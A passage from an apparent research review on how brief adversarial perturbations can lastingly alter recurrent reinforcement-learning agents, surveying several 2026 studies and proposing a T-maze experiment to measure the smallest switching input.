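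Wang and colleagues call this recurrent state contamination. The memory in their main example is a stable linear recurrent unit, so the original and altered runs must converge if they receive the same later observations, and the effect cannot be a switch between attractors of the network. An eigenvalue of 0.99 would still leave 37% of a difference after 100 steps, which is enough to explain the result. They also saw a single noisy frame alter the later choices of a GRU agent. A GRU can have several attractors, but they did not test whether the difference would last or look for the weakest noise that causes it. The later observations came from a recording, so the agent's changed actions could not affect them.

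Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, applied optimised changes to the images seen by four recurrent Dreamer-family agents running in closed loop on 20 simulated control tasks. Disturbing the first half of an episode generally did more harm than disturbing the second half, and the early errors still influenced decisions after the disturbance had stopped. This confirms that timing matters, but an early disturbance also has more time to reduce the reward. Half an episode is a long disturbance, and the harm may have persisted in the robot's position rather than in the agent's memory.

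A lasting internal change does not necessarily change an agent's behaviour. In *Same World, Differently Given*, Pae (2026) gave a grid-world agent a slow internal variable that affects how it processes its observations. After temporary distortions of the agent's senses, this variable tended to adapt less than before, but overall behaviour stayed much the same, so the change is not a switch by the definition used here. Parts of the network were also still learning during the test, so the lasting change may have been in the weights.

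No study has measured the smallest input that switches a recurrent policy between regimes that arose in ordinary training. The pendulum controllers' coexisting bad orbits show that an agent can have a harmful regime nobody intended. But those controllers have no memory, and the search varied only their starting positions and did not test brief disturbances to an agent that was already balancing.

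The T-maze agents would be a good place to start, because many of them have two known attractors and the correct turn is easy to check. An experimenter could show an agent its cue, wait for the hidden state to settle, and then briefly show a weaker version of the opposite cue in the corridor. Repeating this with different strengths, durations and positions, in corridors long enough for any transient to fade, would give the first measurement of how small a perturbation can switch an agent. A search over all the observation channels would have to follow, because the opposite cue is only one of many possible directions of perturbation.
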